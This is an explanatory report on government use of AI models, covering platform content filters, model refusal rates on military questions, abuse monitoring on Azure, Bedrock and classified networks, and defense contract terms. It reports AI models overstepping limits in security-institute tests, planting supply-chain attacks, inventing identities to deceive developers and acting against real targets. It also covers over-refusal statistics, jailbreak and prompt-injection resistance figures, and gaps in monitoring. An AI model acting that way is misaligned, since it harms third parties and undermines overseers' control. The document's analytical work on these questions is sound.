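An agency without approval can still estimate its block rate by running its documents through a test deployment and counting the blocks. It needs a large sample, because even if none of 300 typical documents triggers a block, the true rate could still be about 1%, or around 1,000 blocks a day for an agency that sends 100,000 prompts a day. Harmful prompts that the filter misses are much harder to count. In the invented example, only 10 of the 97,912 prompts that the filter lets through are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one.

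Users can also edit the text before it reaches the filter. Microsoft's moderator suggested that Müller's clinicians review each note and send the model only redacted or approved sections. This might work for a few sensitive phrases in a medical note, but redacting the violence from a report on a bombing would remove much of what the analyst wants summarized.

Switching to another model helps if the model itself was refusing, but not if a filter was blocking the request and the new model is behind the same filter, as another OpenAI model on Azure would be. Moving to another platform might help, because Amazon defines violence more narrowly than Microsoft does, and Google's adjustable filters check only the model's answers.

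An agency could also use a second language model as its filter, with written rules such as allowing summaries of attacks but blocking help with planning one. In *RealHarm*, GPT-4o caught 61 of the 68 harmful conversations when the researchers gave it their own list of hazards, while Azure caught 33. But GPT-4o also flagged 5 of the 68 harmless conversations, while Azure flagged 1. Le Jeune and colleagues note that such models also differ from ordinary filters in cost and speed. The number of false flags also depends on the model. In *Safety-Flag*, general-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of acceptable content, more than any of the four dedicated filters.

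## What does the model still refuse once the platform filter is off?

If Microsoft approves the counterterrorism office's application and an administrator switches off the harm filters, the analyst's bombing report, the captured propaganda and the profiles of militant commanders will all reach the model. The model will probably still refuse some requests because of its own training. How many it refuses depends heavily on which model the office uses. In one test with difficult military questions, models refused anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of them.

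### How training produces refusals

A language model is first trained to predict text, using a huge collection of documents. At this stage it will continue almost any text, including instructions for making explosives if it has learned enough about them. Developers later train it to refuse some requests.

OpenAI starts with written rules, which it calls the Model Spec. It teaches its flagship model to understand these rules through many varied examples of how they apply in real situations, according to the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

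Training on example answers that follow the rules adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In these examples, a question about first aid for blast injuries gets a full answer, and a question about building a pipe bomb gets a short refusal. The model generalizes from these examples, so it may also decline legitimate requests that resemble the refused ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader, often another model, scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader has to reward answering harmless requests as well as declining harmful ones, because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse everything.

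As a simplified example, suppose the grader gives 1 point for answering a legitimate request, subtracts *c* points for helping someone who means harm, and gives 0 points for a refusal. If a share *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm, answering it earns an average of (1 − *p*) − *cp* points. Answering therefore scores higher than refusing only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *c*). The model should refuse when more than 5% of senders mean harm if the penalty is 19 points, and when more than 1% do if the penalty is 99 points.

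Real graders are more elaborate, and the model doesn't consciously work out such odds. But the calculation shows why one model might answer a soldier's question about disarming a roadside bomb and another might refuse. The difference depends on the penalty each developer chose and who they expected to ask.

A model can also give a partial answer. OpenAI's main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses that stay within its safety policies. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details counts as a success, but an analyst who needed those details may find it no more useful than a refusal.

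### Why refusals follow the model from cloud to cloud

Training spreads the tendency to refuse through the same weights that let the model write a summary, so a cloud company can't delete it the way it could delete a list of banned topics. A platform that hosts the model loads a copy of those weights, and the same weights with the same input should give each possible next word practically the same probability on any computer.

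Answers can still vary because the software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same borderline request may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Answers can also vary between applications, because each adds its own system prompt.

Developers write different rules, choose different examples and set different penalties, and they may change all of these for the next version. An agency that upgrades its model may get new refusals without changing its filter settings. This is one reason AWS advises agencies to repeat their tests.

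It isn't always easy to tell whether a new model version caused a refusal. When Mujtaba complained that GPT-5.4 mini on Azure was answering appointment requests with apologies, a Microsoft moderator suggested trying GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 because GPT-5.4 seemed somewhat stricter. But according to another user in the discussion, Mujtaba solved the problem by moving the deployment to a different Azure region. That shouldn't have helped if both regions ran the same weights on the same input. The regions may have had slightly different versions, or the apologies may have come from other software around the model, but nobody in the discussion established which.

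### How often models refuse military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI. The main question writer had served in the Special Forces for 20 years. The veterans looked for realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much.

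To score the responses, software first searched them for a list of phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model judged whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. A vague answer with none of these phrases would have counted as an answer, so the test may have missed some deflections.

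The table shows the results for ten of the models. The rows don't always add up to 100% because of rounding and because the table leaves out responses that lacked information.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
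| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 5.0% | 91.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These conditions come fairly close to a deployment with the platform filter off. The researchers used Amazon Bedrock, which applies no content filter unless a customer adds one, and the developers' own services, and they also ran models themselves. They counted blank responses separately because they suspect that guardrails outside the model caused them. If so, a safeguard outside the model stopped about one in eight questions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

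The results also support the idea that refusals are built into a model's weights and persist wherever it runs. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, so anyone can run it, and it refused 97.0% of the questions. A military version of that model trained by EdgeRunner still refused 96.7% when the researchers ran it with their own software.

Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to compare a request with its rules, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. An agency that turns on reasoning to get better answers could also get more refusals.

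These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If 1% of the invented agency's 100,000 daily prompts resembled the veterans' questions, GPT-5.2 would refuse about 950 of those 1,000 and Claude 4.5 Opus about 450. The agency's filter blocked 1,998 harmless prompts a day, so switching it off might solve only part of the problem.

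Refusal rates also depend on how the questions are worded. The researchers had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and refusal rates fell to 80.5% for GPT-5.2, 29.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 8.9% for DeepSeek R1. But Claude 4.5 Opus refused 76.8% of another set of 1,047 questions, which AI wrote from a list of military topics. The researchers shared only this last set with outsiders, so it is hard to judge how many of the veterans' questions a developer would have good reason to refuse.

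Models almost never refuse questions about the rules of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. AI models drafted the questions and the researchers checked them by hand. One question is about the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

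Only six of the models refused any questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, 9 of 519 (1.7%). DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions. Some of these may not have been real refusals, since the researchers counted as a refusal any response that didn't match one of the three options.

The researchers had also tried to remove violent wording to avoid refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B still refused to answer questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A counterterrorism office can't remove such terms from its reports.

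The office's refusal rate is probably between those in the two tests. Both tests used models that developers have since replaced, although government clouds can be slower to adopt new models. In April 2026, Microsoft still listed GPT-4.1 for Azure Government, and that model refused 87.3% of the veterans' questions.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra without added safeguards

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after both of those studies. For its system card, OpenAI tested the model without system-level safeguards such as classifiers, using difficult conversations based on real traffic. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings.

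OpenAI chose the conversations and judged the answers by its own policies, so a military customer can't infer from the improvement whether Astra would refuse fewer of the veterans' questions than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI also cautions that the error rates don't represent average use, because it selected cases its earlier models had handled poorly.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks on the model alone, using attacker models to write requests for dangerous help with biology, violence and cyberattacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra is less likely to have learned to recognize that attacker's style. OpenAI reports high refusal rates.

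A harder test used attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is a strict standard. If, hypothetically, each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the model would withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. If a separate filter stopped nine out of ten successful attempts, the chance per attempt would fall to 0.1%, and the model and filter together would withstand all 100 about 90% of the time. An agency that removes its filter loses that added protection against a persistent insider.

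Hidden instructions in captured documents are a related risk. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attacks that nobody requested

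The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also run tests in which it switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. OpenAI runs these classifiers itself, and they are separate from Azure's violence filter, so an agency that turns off that filter doesn't recreate the test conditions.

In a test that AISI published on September 28, 2026, models had to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every action the tested model took, so it couldn't reach any real system.

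GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

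These percentages measure how often a model attacked targets outside its assignment. They aren't refusal rates, which measure how often a model declines requests, so the 29.2% doesn't mean that Astra would carry out 29.2% of harmful requests. A model could refuse every question about nerve agents and still exceed its instructions in a task like AISI's.

The rate also depends on the instructions. In AISI results that OpenAI included in the system card earlier that month, Astra showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The published accounts don't explain why the later figure of 29.2% is so much higher than 12%.

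In one of OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than Astra. The company gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in a system outside the assignment. Without cyber safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI's result therefore shows that Astra overstepped more often in one kind of situation, not that it generally oversteps more than Sol. AISI also considers the main limitation of its test to be that the models may have detected that they were in a simulation.

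In an earlier case, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the real internet. CyberScoop reports that on July 28 AISI first noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI eventually counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. These counts don't give a rate for either model, because the 122 runs also included other models.

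OpenAI says the instructions in that challenge listed which networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The instructions didn't specify what the agents could do with their live internet access, and AISI identified this omission as a possible cause.

In December 2026 AISI published a test in which it disabled models' safeguards and told them to take over a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test measured ability and is weak evidence of what the models would refuse in other settings.

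Unrequested attacks by a model are a danger mainly when it can act through other software. In a chat tool that only returns a summary to the analyst, the model has no way to plant code. If an agency connects the same model to its network, the model could plant code there, which a violence filter is not designed to detect.

### How a developer can change refusals for government

The developer can train a separate version of its model. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that only people working in classified environments can use. Anthropic says these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information," understand intelligence and defense documents better, and went through the same safety testing as its other models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the announcement on June 5, 2025.

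Anthropic gave no refusal rates and didn't explain how it had changed the models. The changes were probably meant to let the models work with classified documents. A model might reasonably decline to work with a document marked "secret" on a public website, where it may well be a leak, but such documents are routine on a classified network.

The scoring example from earlier shows how a government model could refuse less without a weaker rule. If 10% of the public who send a certain request mean harm, but only 0.1% of cleared staff do, then with the same 19-point penalty it is best to refuse the public and answer the staff. However, in its announcement Anthropic mentions fewer refusals only for classified material. It doesn't say whether Claude Gov answers more questions about weapons or attacks, which the veterans' questions would test.

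A developer can also change refusals through instructions, without training a new model for each group of users. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. The same technique could in principle make refusals more lenient for approved users.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, sometimes unintentionally. A government could write a low refusal rate into its contract, but the developer would still have to achieve it through training or instructions.

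### Five requests with the filter off

The table applies the rules above to five requests a government user might make. The entries are inferred from those rules rather than tested, so a real model could respond differently. The second column assumes Azure's default settings for an OpenAI model, and the last two columns assume the agency has turned the harm filters off.

| Request | Azure's filter, if it were on | The model's refusal training | Main limit with the filter off |
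| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize threats sent to a public official | Probably blocks many of them as violent | Usually allows a summary, with some mistaken refusals | Developers' rules on law enforcement uses |
| Explain how to clear a roadside bomb | May block the answer because it resembles instructions for violence | Could go either way | Refusal training |
| Rank targets for an attack | Probably blocks an open description of the attack, but may miss a list of codes and coordinates | Varies by model and wording | Refusal training and contract terms |
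| Track residents through purchased location data | Probably does nothing, since none of the four harms covers it | May stop an openly stated plan, but probably not the data work itself | Usage policy and contract terms |
| Make a nerve agent | May miss a question that reads like ordinary chemistry | Very likely refuses | Refusal training, and a developer-run classifier if one is in place |

For the threats, switching off the filter probably solves most of the problem, because the model only has to describe what someone else wrote. The analyst may still get an occasional refusal, and the developer's usage policy still applies.

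Bomb disposal is a harder case because explaining how to disarm a device also reveals how it works and how a bomb maker might prevent someone from disarming it. A model might therefore offer only general advice, such as keeping a safe distance and calling specialists, which is sensible for a member of the public but useless to a disposal specialist.

Whether a model will rank targets may depend on how clearly the request reveals its purpose. A model may refuse to answer "Which of these buildings should we strike first?" but agree to sort a table by "priority score," even if someone will use the result to choose where to strike. The contract might still prohibit that use. Anthropic's demand to exclude lethal autonomous weapons would apply if the ranking went straight to a weapon, but it's less clear that it would cover a list for a human commander.

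The gap between what the written rules prohibit and what the software blocks is widest for tracking residents. An analyst could upload a spreadsheet of phone locations and another of home addresses, then ask the model to match them. Neither file has to contain anything violent, hateful or sexual, and matching tables is routine office work. The terms Anthropic wanted against mass surveillance of Americans might prohibit this match, but they wouldn't stop the model from completing it.

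The nerve agent is the clearest case for refusal, even though a few people have lawful reasons to ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments make small quantities for research on protection. But wrongly helping one person could cause enormous harm, so a developer would set the penalty very high. In the scoring example, a penalty of 99,999 points leads the model to refuse even if only 1 in 50,000 senders intends harm. OpenAI's jailbreak tests and Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 cover biology and cyberattacks. The companies probably guard against chemical weapons in a similar way, though this isn't stated in the descriptions cited here.

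### What a model can't verify

The model can't verify a user's claim to be a bomb disposal technician. An agency's login system can check who its users are, and the agency's chat tool can pass that information to the model in the system prompt, but the model can't verify the system prompt either. If a contractor copied the prompt into an application open to other people, it would still describe every user as a vetted specialist.

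In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. According to Help Net Security, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

A model has even less information for judging whether an order is lawful. In the multiple-choice test by Johns and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 averaged 95.4% on questions about military rules, but the question about the 15 civilians supplied all the facts. In a real operation, someone has to find out who is in the building, how reliable the casualty estimate is and whether the commander has the authority to attack. The model gets at most a written claim about each.

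Whether an agency may use the location data can also depend on how it obtained the records, whose they are and who approved the search. Because any user can write that the legal department has agreed, a model that accepts such statements will help people who lie, but one that ignores them will refuse people who are telling the truth. Someone outside the conversation who can see the authorization should check the claim.

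## Who can still notice misuse when the filters are off?

Suppose an analyst in the counterterrorism office uses the unfiltered deployment to find out where a former partner now lives. No filter blocks the request, and the model may treat it as ordinary research. Other people can notice the misuse only if they can see the prompts or some record of them. On Azure, that could be Microsoft or the agency itself. Microsoft said in May 2026 that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it hosts in this way, so OpenAI couldn't notice it.

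### How Azure's abuse monitoring works

Abuse monitoring begins with classifiers that, like the filter, rate how harmful prompts and answers are. Microsoft said in July 2025 that software then scores the customer's pattern of use. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, are likely to raise the score.

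If the classifiers flag a text or the pattern of use looks abusive, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, software does this review, sometimes using another language model, and the monitoring system doesn't store the text. Microsoft employees may step in when the software is unavailable or its confidence is too low. They need a manager's approval to see the text, and they can confirm or correct the software's result.

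Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abusive behavior, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer doesn't act, Microsoft can suspend or end access. In severe or recurring cases, it can do so without giving the customer that chance.

Customers apply to Microsoft separately to change filters and to change monitoring, so monitoring presumably continues when only the filters are off. But Microsoft doesn't say in its description whether turning off a harm filter affects the classifiers that monitoring relies on.

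The scoring also works poorly for a counterterrorism office. In the earlier invented example, the classifiers flagged 548 of the office's 1,000 lawful prompts a day. The number and severity of those flags could make the office look like a serious abuser. But the analyst looking for a former partner might send only ten polite questions about addresses, which may not trigger any classifier.

### Monitoring without human reviewers

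An agency may not want Microsoft employees to read its prompts, or may have no right to let them. Modified abuse monitoring is meant for such customers, who must apply for it. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts and answers for human review, and its employees no longer read them.

In May 2026, Microsoft said that AI models could still check prompts and answers as they pass through the service. If the models find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits.

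Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether the software would miss more abuse or wrongly flag more lawful work. Either could happen, because employees mainly handle cases the software is unsure about, and a report on a bombing could easily be one of them.

The agency's auditors can check in the Azure portal whether Microsoft has turned off storage for human review. If it has, the JSON view on the Foundry resource's overview page shows "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If that entry is missing, storage for abuse monitoring is still on.

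### Who is left in Azure Government

Commercial customers have to apply for reduced monitoring, but agencies in Azure Government get less monitoring by default. As of June 2026, Microsoft still left it to Azure Government customers to take "reasonable" measures against misuse, without defining "reasonable" or listing the monitoring features it had not enabled.

Human review may be one of the features missing from Azure Government. In July 2025, Microsoft said that no Azure OpenAI feature enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. Microsoft's human reviewers work from stored prompts and answers, so they probably had nothing to read there at the time. Automated review doesn't need stored text and could still have been running.

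The table shows who might notice the analyst's search if the agency had also turned off its filters.

| Who might notice | What they could see | Why they might miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, through software | Prompts and answers, if automated review runs in Azure Government | The questions contain nothing violent, hateful or sexual |
| Microsoft employees | Possibly nothing | Human review may not exist there, and modified monitoring would end it |
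| OpenAI | Nothing | Microsoft doesn't give it the prompts |
| The agency's administrators | Whatever the chat tool records | The agency may keep no logs, or nobody may read them |
| The analyst's supervisor | The analyst's finished work | The search isn't part of that work |

The model might refuse one of the questions, but a refusal alerts nobody unless the agency's software records it and someone reads the record.

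The agency therefore has to do most of the detecting itself. It could log each prompt with the user's name and have someone read a random sample. Suppose the analyst sends one improper prompt every working day, and a reviewer reads 5% of the office's prompts. Over 20 working days, the reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the improper prompts. If the reviewer reads only 1%, the chance falls to 18%. To recognize the misuse, the reviewer also has to realize that the person in the prompt has nothing to do with the office's work.

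Annotate mode would help less with noticing misuse than it does with measuring how often the filters block prompts by mistake. It would label hundreds of lawful prompts about attacks and probably none about the former partner. Searching the logs for names that don't appear in any open case would be more useful.

These checks can catch an employee who breaks the agency's rules. They are much weaker if the head of the office ordered the misuse and the reviewer reports to that person. In that case, someone outside the office would need access to the logs, because Microsoft may not be watching closely enough to notice.

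### Abuse detection on Amazon Bedrock

Removing a guardrail on Bedrock doesn't turn off the platform's abuse detection, which AWS described in June 2026 as fully automated. Classifiers assigned each text a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS used the results to look for recurring behavior. AWS didn't store prompts or answers, and none of its employees read them. AWS said it might share "classifier metrics" with the model's developer, who might learn from them how often the model's traffic triggered a classifier, but not what anyone had written.

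By November 2026, AWS had different rules for some models:

| Model | What AWS keeps for up to 30 days | Who may review it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models, except the gpt-oss family | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | Software |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Software; AWS may also have people review flagged traffic |

Some misuse becomes visible only when software compares messages from different days, which requires storing them. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to keep any of their traffic with OpenAI's models. For the two Claude models, customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program have the same exemption through December 31, 2026. AWS can't examine old messages from customers with these exemptions.

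AWS doesn't share the stored text with developers. Its November description no longer mentions sharing classifier metrics, so it's unclear whether developers still receive them. AWS also says developers have no access to the accounts where Bedrock runs their models. A developer would probably learn of misuse on Bedrock only from AWS, the customer or the press.

If AWS detects a possible violation, it can email the customer to ask about it. It may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply or doesn't comply with the rules. An agency that bought Bedrock through a contractor should check who receives those emails.

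AWS doesn't state clearly whether abuse detection runs in GovCloud. In September 2026, its page on how Bedrock differs there didn't list abuse detection as a difference. This suggests that it works as it does elsewhere, but an agency that relies on it should ask AWS to confirm. On the same page, AWS lists the few kinds of data that may leave GovCloud and says everything else stays. Classifier metrics aren't on that list, so developers may receive nothing from GovCloud, unless AWS doesn't count the metrics as customer data.

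### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

Anthropic says it has no visibility into how the Pentagon uses its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In April 2026, the company told a federal appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude after deployment on classified military networks, the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports.

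A second court examined the claim in more detail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. The company can't view the department's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before allowing its use.

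Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. But the government had a strong reason to challenge it, because its case originally relied on Anthropic having such access. On March 17, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. This retreat makes Anthropic's account much more credible than it would be on the company's word alone.

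Claude Gov has a small monitoring system, which gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the system can't block anything or change the model's answers. The order doesn't say who can read the scores. If nobody in the department reads them, they won't help anyone notice misuse.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was therefore "a purely contractual limit", in the court's words. In commercial use, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, but on a classified network the company would depend on the department or a contractor to tell it about a violation.

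One disputed episode shows how that might happen. The government complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The order doesn't explain how the executive knew about the operation, but Anthropic couldn't have learned of it by reading the prompts.

In a later ruling, on September 25, 2026, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude as "manipulating" the product. Anthropic trains the model before delivering it, so the ruling doesn't contradict the finding that Anthropic has no access to the model afterward.

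### Can OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI claims to have much more access than Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company runs its own safety stack in the department's classified cloud deployment. OpenAI expects that running and updating classifiers there will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also plans to involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances.

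This arrangement would have to differ from ordinary Azure, where Microsoft doesn't share prompts with OpenAI. An agency that uses an OpenAI model through Azure or Bedrock can't assume that OpenAI is checking for violations.

To verify the limits, OpenAI would need to run its classifiers on all the prompts and answers, or at least a representative sample. Someone at OpenAI would also need permission to read the flagged text. A security clearance may not be enough, because access to classified material also depends on whether a person needs it for their work. Finally, OpenAI would need a way to send new classifiers into the closed network and get results from its staff there.

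Even with all the text, OpenAI might not know enough about how the department used it.

| Limit | What a classifier might find | What OpenAI would also need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass domestic surveillance | A request to match phone locations with home addresses | Whether the people are Americans, and how many the wider program covers |
| Directing autonomous weapons | A ranked list of targets | Whether a person or a weapon acts on the list |
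| High-stakes automated decisions | Advice to deny someone a benefit | Whether an official reviews the advice before it takes effect |

OpenAI relies partly on where its model runs to prevent its use in fully autonomous weapons. Its agreement allows only cloud deployment, and OpenAI argues that such a weapon would need a model on an edge device, such as a computer inside a drone. This restriction makes one kind of violation harder even without monitoring. But a model in the cloud could still send a target list to other software, and OpenAI might not see what that software did with it.

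Classifiers are also better at finding violations than at showing that none occurred. Suppose a surveillance program sends 50 prompts, and the classifier has a 90% chance of catching each one. If its errors are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one. But if the prompts all contain the same kind of table, a classifier that misses the first could miss all 50.

False alarms would take up a lot of staff time. If the department sent 100,000 harmless prompts a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of them, reviewers would have 2,000 to read. At two minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work a day, enough for more than eight full-time reviewers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of cleared staff or specify what they may read.

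The announcement also cites no outside confirmation that the verification works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in an order. He runs a competitor, and the court didn't assess whether he was right. OpenAI criticizes other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The court's account of Claude Gov partly supports that criticism but doesn't show that OpenAI's alternative works. Neither company's statements show what Google or xAI can see on classified networks.

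Cleared outsiders could test OpenAI's claim by planting known violations in the deployment and counting how many of them OpenAI reports. They would need to include disguised cases, such as location tables with no explanation. Even if OpenAI caught all of 50 planted violations, it could still be missing about 6% of similar ones.

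## What do the defense contracts say about filters and refusals?

The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers could answer questions that the platforms' documentation leaves open, such as whether a developer must loosen its filters on request or supply a model that refuses less. Most of the relevant text is secret. The public evidence is heavily redacted contract files, a few clauses that OpenAI published, court records and press reports, and these sources conflict on important points.

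### The 2025 prototype agreements

OpenAI was the first of four developers to get a prototype agreement. In June 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the company had won a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for office work and combat operations. In July, CDAO announced awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The Pentagon initially set aside just under $2 million for OpenAI, far below the ceiling. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a potential value of $1,999,999. It also shows that the agreement now runs until June 15, 2027, a year longer than planned, and that its listed value has risen by one dollar. OpenAI's contract is an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from many federal purchasing rules. This leaves more of the terms to negotiation, possibly including those on filters and refusals.

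The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract files on the four companies, which the news outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). All four agreements call for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon may also brief the developers on its missions and give them test data based on its own tasks.

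This exchange could affect refusals even if no clause mentions them. If the Pentagon gave a developer a thousand realistic requests from military staff, the developer could count how many its model declined and train the next version to decline fewer. The files don't show whether any company has done this. Later versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions of those items.

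### What "any lawful use" covers

When OpenAI announced its 2025 contract, it said that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. The Pentagon soon began asking developers to drop such conditions. In the fall of 2025, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

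On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every supplier. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, required an "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The requirement is in a subsection whose title favors "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism".

An "any lawful use" provision changes only what the contract permits, so a model may still refuse a lawful request to rank targets. The developer has arguably complied with the contract, because it hasn't forbidden the use. To get an answer, the Pentagon would need another clause requiring the developer to loosen its filters or supply a different model.

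The Pentagon therefore has a reason to negotiate over the software as well as the permitted uses. Two clauses, one that the Pentagon proposed to OpenAI and one that Google reportedly accepted, would give the government some influence over what the software blocks or refuses.

### OpenAI's safety stack

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. OpenAI published its account of the deal the next day and updated it on March 2.

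OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and deploys its models only through the cloud. It also said it wasn't giving the department "'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models". A model without safety training would lack refusal training, so this promise applies to both the model and the classifiers around it. OpenAI added that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

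A developer could keep these promises and still supply a model that refuses much less than the public version. OpenAI didn't specify which safeguards are "key", and full discretion over a safety stack includes the freedom to loosen it. A developer can also train a model to follow safety rules that are more permissive for military users. That model would still be safety-trained, and nobody could fairly say its guardrails were off.

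The contract clauses that OpenAI published mainly cover how the department may use the system. The department may use it "for all lawful purposes", subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The March update added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers.

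None of these clauses mentions classifiers, refusals or the safety stack, so the evidence that OpenAI controls its safeguards is its own description of the agreement. The contract may well contain a clause that guarantees this control, but OpenAI hasn't published one. The evidence for the cloud-only limit is slightly better, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that the agreement itself restricts the models to "cloud networks".

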